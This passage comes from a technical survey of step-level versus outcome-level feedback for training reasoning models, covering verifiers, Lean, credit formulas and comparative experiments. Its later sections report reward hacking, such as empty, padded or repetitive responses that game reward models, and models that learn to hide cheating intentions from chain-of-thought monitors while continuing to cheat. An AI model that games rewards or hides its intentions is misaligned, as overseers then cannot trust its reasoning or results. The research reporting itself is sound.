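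Kong and colleagues also question labelling only the first error, because proofs written by models often contain a small slip before the flaw that invalidates the argument. Their experts read each proof to the end, recorded the slips that a minor correction would repair, and separately marked the first fatal error. With these labels, a harmless slip such as "144 pencils make ten dozen" would not cause every later step to be marked wrong.

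They then trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 94 new proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised its F1 score from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding agreement with the experts' analyses as well raised it to 69.0. The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 valid proofs, which the original models had produced by repairing faulty ones. Before that, most of the training proofs were invalid and the verifier rejected too many sound arguments. The addition raised its score to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

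### Steps that rely on much earlier text

A step in a long proof may use a result from many pages earlier, so the judge needs the exact statement of that result. In one attempted solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, the model showed that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and −*d*. A later lemma relied on the stronger claim that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

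Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, caught this error by having a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A judge checks each block separately, seeing only that block and the earlier conclusions it uses, which the judge takes as given. Longer proofs need more checks, but each check covers about the same amount of text. Another model then decides which of the reported faults are serious.

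A small test on research mathematics used 16 proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors by checking blocks and 54% by reading whole proofs, and in both cases about three-quarters of the faults it reported were real. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors after eight attempts with either method. The rewritten blocks may also not faithfully reproduce the original argument.

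### Lean and executable checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem in formal notation and proves it with a series of commands called tactics. Lean tracks the available facts and the goals still to be proved. If a tactic cannot change these goals in a way that the rules of logic allow, Lean reports an error at that point. Once no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof. An accepted proof is valid unless the kernel has a bug or the author has added a false assumption.

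An author can also divide the proof into intermediate claims. If the proof of one claim fails, Lean can provisionally assume the claim and check the next. In the pencil chain, it would reject 8 × 15 = 110 but accept 144 − 110 = 34. This separates steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit one, a distinction that model judges often get wrong.

The simplest way to train with Lean is to reward only complete proofs that compile, which is outcome supervision with a very reliable grader. Lean's error messages also make step rewards possible, because a training procedure can credit the tactics before the first failure and penalise the tactic that failed. Lean can check whether a tactic is legal no matter how far it is from the end of the proof, but it doesn't measure how much the tactic contributes to success. A model could prove 6 × 24 = 144 ten times, or split a problem into cases that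 don't help solve it, and every step would pass.

Lean also does not check whether the formal statement matches the original question, so someone still has to compare the two. For example, Lean will accept a proof that (6 × 24 − 15 × 2) / 2 = 57, which is true but gives each office 57 pencils instead of 12.

Translation into Lean has also taken a lot of work. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formal libraries do not cover much of modern research mathematics and that formalising a research result can take months or years of expert effort.

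Running code takes fewer resources but is only a partial check. A program can confirm that 8 × 15 is 120, but not that the problem calls for 8 × 15 rather than 15 × 2, and a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts a chain into a structured form that a program can compile and check step by step. A model still judges deductions that do not fit this form. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the combined system had a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4%. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps, so checking very long chains takes a lot of compute.

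*LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of matrix calculations, uses the algebra program SymPy to certify the right answer and a model to trace each failed solution to its first wrong value. SymPy's result is exact but does not identify the faulty step, so locating the error still depends on the model.

### Random errors and shared blind spots

Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts reduces independent errors but not systematic ones. If a judge mislabels each step with a probability of 20%, independently each time it looks, a majority of nine verdicts is wrong only 2% of the time. If the judge's only error is that it always accepts one kind of flawed step, and such steps make up 20% of the total, then 20% of the labels will be wrong however many verdicts are taken.

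When one model judges the same step repeatedly, it seems to repeat many of its errors, so voting doesn't remove them. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B and found almost no improvement over a single verdict. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task that benefits from longer thought, but repeated errors could also explain the result.

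Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that provides clearer evidence. In a single pass, it accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run accepted it. If the errors had been independent, this rule would have rejected nearly every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of the valid ones. Instead, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, so the verifier must have given the same verdict on most proofs every time.

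Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that a verifier detects only occasionally. If the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But false alarms also accumulate. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per analysis, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time, which is why the meta-verifier has to filter the reported flaws. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the automatic procedure labels a proof with only that flaw as perfect and trains the next verifier to accept the same flaw.

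Using several different models is an obvious remedy, but their errors overlap as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula that Emadi applied to rollouts gives the number of independent judges they were worth:

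9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones. This limit applies here because the aim is a low error rate over many different items. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. Steps in mathematics are usually less ambiguous, so the figure of 2.2 may not carry over to them.

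Other evidence is mixed on whether different judges make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and specialised decision models. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Two judges that were each independently wrong on 20% of items would share about 11% of their combined errors, so even this modest overlap may partly reflect shared weaknesses.

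A formal checker has different weaknesses from a language model and will not accept a gap because the argument sounds plausible. But the check is no longer independent if the same model solves the problem and translates it into Lean. If the model has mistaken the number of offices for the number of classes, its translation can repeat the mistake, and Lean will then confirm the wrong answer that each office gets 57 pencils.

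## Turning step scores into a training signal

A checker scores each step, but training has to raise or lower each step's probability by a definite amount. Developers therefore need a formula to convert scores into credit, and a bad formula can train the wrong behaviour even if every score is correct. For example, rewarding each correct step encourages a model to write more correct steps, whether or not the problem needs them.

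### Sum, product or minimum

If a correct step scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, adding up the scores gives the number of correct steps. Emadi argues that when a single error ruins the whole chain, the target should instead be the product of the scores, which is 1 only if every step is correct. In a chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, 99 steps are correct on average, but the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time.

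According to Emadi, systems that maximise the sum learn to write chains that are mostly correct but still invalid. The example doesn't prove this, because making each step more accurate raises both the sum and the product. The two targets conflict when a model can either scatter its errors over many chains or concentrate them in a few. A model that instead wrote a flawless chain half the time and a chain with ten errors the other half would average only 95 correct steps, so its sum would be lower, but it would solve 50% of problems instead of 37%.

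The product is harder to learn from. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected sum for *H* steps is *Hp* and the expected product is *p*^*H*. Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of its target:

gradient of the sum = *H* · ∇*p*

gradient of the product = *H* · *p*^(*H* − 1) · ∇*p*

For 100 steps and *p* = 0.95, the extra factor is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006. Larger parameter updates could make up for this factor, since both gradients point in the same direction here. The bigger obstacle is that only 0.6% of chains would be fully correct, so 91% of groups of 16 would contain no correct chain for GRPO to compare with the incorrect ones.

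Emadi proposes starting with the sum and gradually shifting to the product:

target = (1 − λ) · expected sum + λ · expected product

The weight λ starts near 0 and rises towards 1 as the model's steps become more accurate. If the two gradients do not oppose each other, any λ up to 0.5 keeps at least half of the sum's gradient. But with λ = 0.5, the product supplies only 0.6% of the combined gradient at 95% accuracy per step, 27% at 99% and 48% at 99.9%. So for most of training, the mixture would behave almost exactly like the sum. Emadi reports no training run that uses this schedule.

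A third option is the minimum, which gives the whole chain the score of its worst step. The next table compares the three for scores between 0 and 1.

| Chain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each scoring 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 20 steps, each scoring 0.9 | 18.0 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 9 steps scoring 1 and one scoring 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The sum doubles when the chain's length doubles, and it is slightly higher for the chain with a probable error than for the ten-step chain without one. The product falls as a chain gets longer, even if the extra steps are as good as the rest. The minimum does not depend on length in these examples, but it is the same whether a chain contains one bad step or several.

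The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct only if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Many process reward models instead score the whole prefix up to each step. Multiplying those scores would count an early error again at every later step.

Emadi looked for mismatches between correct steps and correct answers in 50 solutions to grade-school problems. A simple program checked whether the calculations in each step were numerically consistent. Eight solutions (16%), each 23 to 48 steps long, had an average step score of at least 0.80 but ended in a wrong answer. In six of the eight, every step passed because the program could not detect errors in setting up the problem or in reading off the final answer.

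The test is weak evidence even as an illustration, which is what Emadi calls it. Those six chains also have a perfect product, so multiplying the scores would not have caught them. Only the other two chains, 4% of the sample, could illustrate the difference between a sum and a product. The six show that a checker had a blind spot, which combining its scores differently cannot fix.

### Rewarding value and rewarding progress

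Some step scores estimate the value of a prefix. That value includes everything that earlier steps achieved, so using it directly as the reward gives a high reward even to a step that adds nothing, if the chain was already in a good position.

In the pencil problem, the values after the five steps of the wrong chain are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. A correct chain might have values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1. A model could also restate step 1 five times before continuing the wrong chain, with the value staying at 0.80 each time.

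| Chain | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.63 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.97 | −0.80 |
| Wrong, with step 1 restated five times | 4.97 | −0.80 |

Rewarding values gives the padded wrong chain the highest score of the three. Rewarding advantages ranks the chains correctly, because a restatement doesn't change the value and so has an advantage of zero.

Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding values can also fail without any padding. In their example, a learner chooses between two routes, B and C, and then between a good and a bad finish. Route B gives a reward of 1 with the good finish and 0 with the bad one, while route C gives 2/3 or 1/2. The best policy takes B and finishes well. If the values come from a reference policy that always finishes badly, B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2. With a good finish, the value rewards then add up to 0 + 1 = 1 for B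 and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for C. A learner that maximises these rewards therefore takes C and gets a true reward of 2/3 instead of 1.

Advantages measured with the same reference policy lead to the right choice. Route B brings 0 + 1 = 1, and route C brings 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Jia and colleagues proved that this always works. For any policy π and any fixed reference policy μ,

expected sum of π's advantages under μ = performance of π − performance of μ

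The last term is the same for every π, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. This holds whether the reference policy is strong or weak.

The theorem is exact only for exact advantages. With estimates, the learner's shortfall is at most

2*H* · √*C* · *e* + (shortfall in maximising the estimated rewards)

where *e* is the root-mean-square error of the estimates and *C* measures how well the data cover every state and action that some policy could reach. For 100 steps, *C* = 4 and an error of only 0.001, the first term is already 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the earlier results of Jia and colleagues, *C* can also be enormous when each state is a whole text. For long chains, the theorem is a good reason to prefer advantages to values, but it does not guarantee that estimated advantages will train a good model.

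Setlur and colleagues had already used this freedom to choose the reference policy in *Rewarding Progress* in 2024. They measured progress with rollouts from a separate model, called a prover, and used the resulting advantages to train the model that wrote the chains. The choice of prover affects how easily training can find the best policy, but not which policy is best. In the pencil problem, if the model being trained acts as its own prover, the drop in value at the wrong product reaches two standard errors with two or three rollouts from each prefix. With the stronger model that nearly always notices the mistake, this takes about 300. A prover that almost never solves the problem is no more useful, because its values are close to zero whatever the step. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the model being trained could still improve it.

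### Credit from the worst step

A validity checker scores each step separately, so its scores do not cancel like advantages when a model adds steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the usual practice of adding up such scores for many failures in training with process reward models. In that practice, the credit for step *t* is the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

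*r*_*t* + *r*_(*t*+1) + … + *r*_*n*

Their alternative finds the lowest-scoring step in the chain. That step and every step before it receive its score as credit, and every later step receives zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to the lowest-scoring one, while the later steps cannot change the minimum score.

The next table applies both rules to the pencil chain, preceded by three harmless remarks about how to approach the problem. The scores are invented, and good steps get positive scores while bad steps get negative ones.

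| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First remark | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Second remark | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Third remark | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 6 × 24 = 144 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 8 × 15 = 110 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| 144 − 110 = 34 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Half of 34 is 17 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Answer: 17 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, the remarks earn positive credit even though the answer is wrong, and the attempt to solve the problem earns negative credit. Training would therefore make the remarks more likely and the attempt less likely. Cheng and colleagues show this in a real chain with three introductory steps and six solution steps. Using the minimum removes the reward for remarks, but it penalizes the correct product 6 × 24 = 144 as much as the wrong one. As with outcome supervision, only comparisons with other chains can remove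 this penalty from the correct step.

In practice, they use a smooth version of the minimum. Each score *r*_*i* is multiplied by the weight

exp(−*r*_*i*/*T*) / (exp(−*r*_1/*T*) + … + exp(−*r*_*n*/*T*))

and the usual code then adds up the results. With *T* = 0.1, the setting in their experiments, the wrong product in the table would get about 98% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Using the minimum instead, with the same reward model, kept training stable for over 200 updates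 and raised accuracy to 49.3%.

With the minimum and answer checks on a tenth of the problems, accuracy reached 53.3%, the best result for this model. Most of the extra gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose by less than a point. The main comparison was between the sum and the minimum, so it doesn't show whether rewarding progress would have worked equally well.

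### Scores that multiply to the chance of success

Conditional reward modelling builds the product into the scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict *h*(*t*), the probability that the chain goes wrong at step *t* if it was still sound before. The probability that the chain is sound after step *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) · (1 − *h*(2)) · … · (1 − *h*(*t*))

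and the reward for the step is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

reward of step *t* = log *S*(*t*) − log *S*(*t* − 1) = log(1 − *h*(*t*))

For the pencil chain, suppose the model predicts *h* = 0.02, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The rewards are −0.02, −2.30, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, so nearly all the penalty falls on the second step, which contains the wrong product. The later steps receive small penalties even though they build on that product, because each prediction is conditional on all earlier steps being sound.

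Taking the logarithm also fixes the product's small gradient. In Emadi's example with 100 steps and 95% accuracy per step, it raises the gradient from 0.006 to 1.05 times that of the sum. Emadi's gradual shift from one target to the other would then be unnecessary if the step probabilities are accurate.

The reward model learns these probabilities from chains with right and wrong answers, with the first error labeled in each wrong chain. Training raises *S* at the end of the right chains and lowers it at the end of the wrong ones. It also raises the probability that the first error in each wrong chain is at the labeled step. The labels came from Math-Shepherd, whose rollouts can miss errors that a model later repairs. The method also assumes that a chain can never recover from a wrong state, which fits reasoning models poorly because they often do recover.

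Zhang and colleagues justify the rewards with potential-based shaping, a technique that adds the change in some function of the state to each step's reward. Over a whole chain, these changes sum to the function's last value minus its first, so the best policy stays the same if the last value is the same for every chain. In this case the last value is log *S* at the end of the chain, which differs between chains. The guarantee therefore does not apply to training that uses these rewards without checking answers. Such training works only to the extent that the reward model distinguishes good chains from bad ones.

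When the reward model chose which partial solutions Qwen2.5-Math-7B should continue in a search with 100 candidates, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best competing reward model. The gain on Chinese college entrance examination questions was larger, from 43.8% to 48.4%. When the reward model only chose among complete solutions, it usually ranked at or near the top, but the margins were smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning the method matched training on checked answers, whereas with some other reward models, rewards rose while accuracy fell.

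### Redistributing credit from the outcome

Step feedback can also divide up the credit that the outcome supplies, without adding any of its own. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, do this for agents that take a series of actions, such as searching for information or buying something in a simulated web shop. Their method, TASPO, starts from the GRPO advantage *A* of the whole attempt and multiplies it by a weight for each turn:

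credit of turn *t* = *A* · *w*_*t*

Every weight lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is less than 1, so each turn's credit keeps the sign of the outcome's credit. The weights average 1 over the attempt, so weighting doesn't change the average credit.

The weights come from advice. A model studies the successful attempts at a task and extracts conditions for success, such as an action that has to come before another. It then checks which pieces of advice apply to the attempt under review. The agent's own model calculates how probable each action was with and without this advice in its prompt. If the advice makes an action more probable than it makes the average action in the attempt, the action has positive relative support, *d*_*t*. The weight is

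*w*_*t* = 1 + (ε/2) · (*q*_*t* − average *q*), with *q*_*t* = tanh(sign(*A*) · *d*_*t* / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights respond. The sign of *A* ensures that a well-supported action gets more of the credit in a successful attempt and less of the blame in a failed one.

If we treat the five steps of the pencil chain as turns, GRPO gives each one an advantage of −1.73. With ε = 0.5 and the greatest possible difference in support between the wrong product and the other steps, the weights are 1.4 for the wrong product and 0.9 for each of the others. The advantage becomes −2.42 for the wrong product and −1.56 for each other step. Most of the blame still falls on steps that did not introduce the error, because the weighting limits the influence of an unreliable signal.

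Yang and colleagues tested TASPO on three sets of agent tasks, using three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It beat GRPO in all nine combinations, by an average of 10.6 percentage points, though the gain on question answering with the 7-billion-parameter model was only 1.2 points. Its lead over other recent methods that use similar guidance was less consistent.

The same kind of signal worked poorly when it replaced outcome credit. On simulated household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 28.1% of the time when trained only to match the predictions it made with extra guidance, compared with 74.2% with GRPO and 86.3% with TASPO. So a step signal too weak to train a model alone may still help divide credit among steps. These experiments used a change in probability as the signal. The weighting formula could use a checker's correctness scores instead, but the experiments did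 not test this.

Redistribution cannot help when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero and weighting them has no effect. Successes are very rare in long brittle chains, so redistribution would leave nearly every group of attempts without a signal. Rewards directly from a checker can still provide one then, but they expose training to the checker's mistakes.

### Earning step rewards without solving the problem

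A checker that scores ordinary solutions correctly may misjudge the unusual ones that training produces. Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for its score. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker, and each update doubles the odds of such a response. After ten updates, about half of all responses exploit the flaw. A low error rate on a fixed set of solutions is therefore weak evidence that a checker will be reliable during training.

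Cheng and colleagues found several such behaviours. When they trained on the sum of the step scores, their model wrote introductory thoughts and never reached the solution. When they compared each chain with a baseline, the average score per step in the rest of its group, chains with more steps were penalised. The model learned to put its entire response into a single, very long step, so the reward model could no longer check the reasoning step by step. They avoided this by calculating the baseline for tokens instead of steps.

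Scoring a response by its lowest step score encourages the model to write as few steps as possible instead of padding, because any further step might become the new worst one. Cheng and colleagues' model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model gave these responses high scores because it judged each step from the text up to that point, which did not show that no solution would follow.

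In the run that used only step rewards and the minimum, this failure appeared at about the 270th update, when rewards kept rising but the share of right answers fell sharply. It also occurred in every other experiment of this kind, so using the minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. The reward model scored only 57.5 on ProcessBench, and a better one might have delayed the failure longer. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept empty responses from taking over, since they contain no right answer.

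Checking the answer does not rule out every undesirable response. In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the answer checks but doubled the weight of the step rewards, and the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the checks. The first appeared at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. Giving such responses a reward of zero helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed. Their process reward model did not penalise the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it.

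Each formula therefore has its own weakness. A sum of positive scores rewards extra steps, while a product or minimum favours short, cautious responses. Rewarding true advantages gives no credit for restating known facts, but errors in the value estimates can bring that credit back. In TASPO, padding a failed attempt cannot turn its blame into credit. Training also averages over the turns, so adding turns to a successful attempt does not increase its total credit. None of these formulas helps if the checker gives a flawed solution the same score as a sound one.

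### Penalising what the reasoning admits

Step feedback acts directly on the written reasoning, and its effect depends on what it penalises. Marking 8 × 15 = 110 as wrong penalises a false statement, and the obvious way to avoid the penalty is to calculate correctly. But if the model writes "the program only checks the last line, so I will guess", that sentence may accurately describe what it is about to do. If training penalises the sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by guessing without saying so.

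In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and had a second model read its reasoning for signs that it intended to. When used only as a monitor, the second model caught many cases of cheating that were hard to detect from the actions alone. When the researchers made its assessment part of the reward, a small amount of training improved the first model's behaviour. With more training, the first model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

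Google observed a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

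According to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, those the model didn't mention would have increased from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have decreased only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the drop in shortcut-related terms came from the model writing less about its shortcuts, and very little from it taking fewer of them openly.

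In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The effect may vary in size between models, because some control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Vincent Cheng notes in the same post that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's.

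Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, partly for this reason. Developers can still have a monitor look for admissions of cheating, as long as its findings do not affect the reward. They can penalise the cheating itself, for instance when a program detects that an agent has altered the tests it was supposed to pass.

A checker of mathematical steps would then judge only whether a claim is true and follows from what came before, and would ignore statements about doubts, guesses or intentions. This separation is hard to maintain. If a model writes "8 × 15 = 110. Wait, that should be 120", the first claim is false, and scoring the passage by its worst step penalises all of it. The model could learn to calculate more carefully, or to leave its mistakes and corrections out of the text. Judging a passage after the model has had a chance to correct itself would reduce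 the incentive to hide errors. But any reward for sound-looking steps still favours reasoning that passes the checker, even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

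## Experiments that compare step feedback with outcome feedback

If outcome feedback gives less information about steps further from the end of a chain, step feedback should help more as chains get longer. A direct test would train the same model with each kind of feedback at several chain lengths. The best-known comparisons used short problems, and most experiments on long tasks either don't test step feedback or change other things along with the length.

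### Two early studies

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems that take about six steps to solve. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step is an example to follow. The researchers then sampled 96 solutions per test problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

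| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
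| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer accuracy was similar in each pairing, but models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The last column is imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The figure of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. Outcome supervision required one to four tokens of human-written text per question, compared with hundreds for process supervision.

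Only the last two rows compare step scores with outcome-trained scores during reinforcement learning. In the process version, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the language model then trained on the resulting chains. This gave no advantage over training on whole solutions picked by the outcome reward model.

The two reward models had much in common. The outcome reward model learned from the final results of up to 680,000 sampled solutions. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final results only 77% of the time, so it had largely learned to check steps. Fan and colleagues later used this effect to train judges from outcomes. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and then learned from 1,560 solutions with human step labels. Uesato and colleagues expected the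 two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics, where undesirable behaviour can more easily lead to a highly rated result.

Lightman and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with a stronger model, competition problems and far more human step labels. Their process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical sets, using their large process reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Step labels again gave better results, at every data set size. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* states that it is unknown how far these results extend beyond mathematics.

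Choosing among finished solutions does not test credit assignment during training. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, and the reward model only had to score good solutions above bad ones. A low score for a flawed solution is equally useful whether the reward model places the error at step 3 or step 30. During training, however, placing the error at the wrong step changes what the model learns. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the same human labels, and training with the sum of its step scores still collapsed. Good labels can therefore improve selection even when training with the resulting reward model fails.

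### Outcome-only training on long chains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the leading example of a model that learned long reasoning without step feedback. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70% during training. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1's responses to 2025 AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens, many times the length of the chains that Uesato and colleagues studied.

DeepSeek-AI had also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a language model will learn to exploit a trained reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI accepted that process reward models can rank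 finished responses and guide a search, but judged the benefit too small for the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

These objections concern the available checkers and do not show that outcomes contain enough evidence about every step. DeepSeek-AI also published no matching run with good step feedback. Conditions favoured outcome supervision because the model already solved about one in six AIME problems before training, which gave it successes to learn from, and because reasoning models can often repair their errors. The result proves that models can learn to write long, successful chains from outcomes, but it does not prove that step feedback would have been worse.

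### Partial marks for a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and process rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school math problems with GRPO. They used five attempts per question and 580 updates for each type of reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty if the chain had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

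| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

A ten-point gap is too large to come from the choice of 1,319 test questions, although separate training runs with the same reward may also differ. The comparison used the same number of attempts for both rewards, but the process reward had the advantage of a worked solution to every question.

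Palandye and colleagues reduced the step scores to one number per chain, which GRPO then applied to every token, so the experiment does not test credit for individual steps. In the original pencil chain, only the first of five steps is right, so the process reward would be 0.2. A chain with an error only in its last step would get 0.8. Outcome supervision would give both chains the same reward. The process reward is higher for the second chain, but it applies to all five steps, including the wrong one. The gain therefore shows that partial marks can help a weak model, which is a different benefit from locating errors.

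The quality of the reasoning did not improve with accuracy. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process rewards led to more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference, but their results on a sample of 45 questions show the opposite. With the process reward alone, 22% of chains were logically sound and chain length differed from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 40% and 3.6 steps with the outcome reward alone. Uesato and colleagues had found similar accuracy and better reasoning with process supervision, so the two studies disagree on both measures. A reward for matching reference calculations provides much narrower step feedback than a human solution does.

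### Agents that act over many turns

An agent's environment often shows immediately whether an action achieved anything, so step feedback for agents can be easy to collect. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such feedback in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Its method, BEACON, detects when the agent reaches a milestone, such as picking up an object or heating it. BEACON rewards each action on the way to a milestone, and actions closer to the milestone earn larger rewards. It then compares these rewards among attempts that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

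The comparison also included GiGPO, which uses no milestones. It finds states that recur across attempts at the same task and compares the actions the agent took in those states, much like the methods that pool data across chains with the same intermediate state. All methods used the same training settings. The next table gives success rates by the number of actions in the shortest solution.

| Model | Shortest solution | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON | Share of GRPO's failures that BEACON removed |
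|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 4 actions | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% | 86% |
| | 5 to 7 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% | 50% |
| | More than 7 | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% | 85% |
| 7 billion parameters | Up to 4 actions | 84.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 69% |
| | 5 to 7 | 79.7% | 91.8% | 94.9% | 75% |
| | More than 7 | 64.7% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 72% |

BEACON's lead over GRPO, in percentage points, was largest on the longest tasks for both models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with task length. But GRPO also failed most often on those tasks, which left more room for improvement. The share of GRPO's failures that BEACON removed shows no clear trend with length.

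GiGPO achieved more than half of the gain on the longest tasks using final results alone, without milestones. With the smaller model, BEACON led GiGPO by 13 points on the longest tasks and 6 on the shortest. With the larger model, it led by 11 points on the longest tasks and 1.5 on the shortest. BEACON's wider lead on the longest tasks is the best evidence in these experiments that step feedback helps more on longer tasks.

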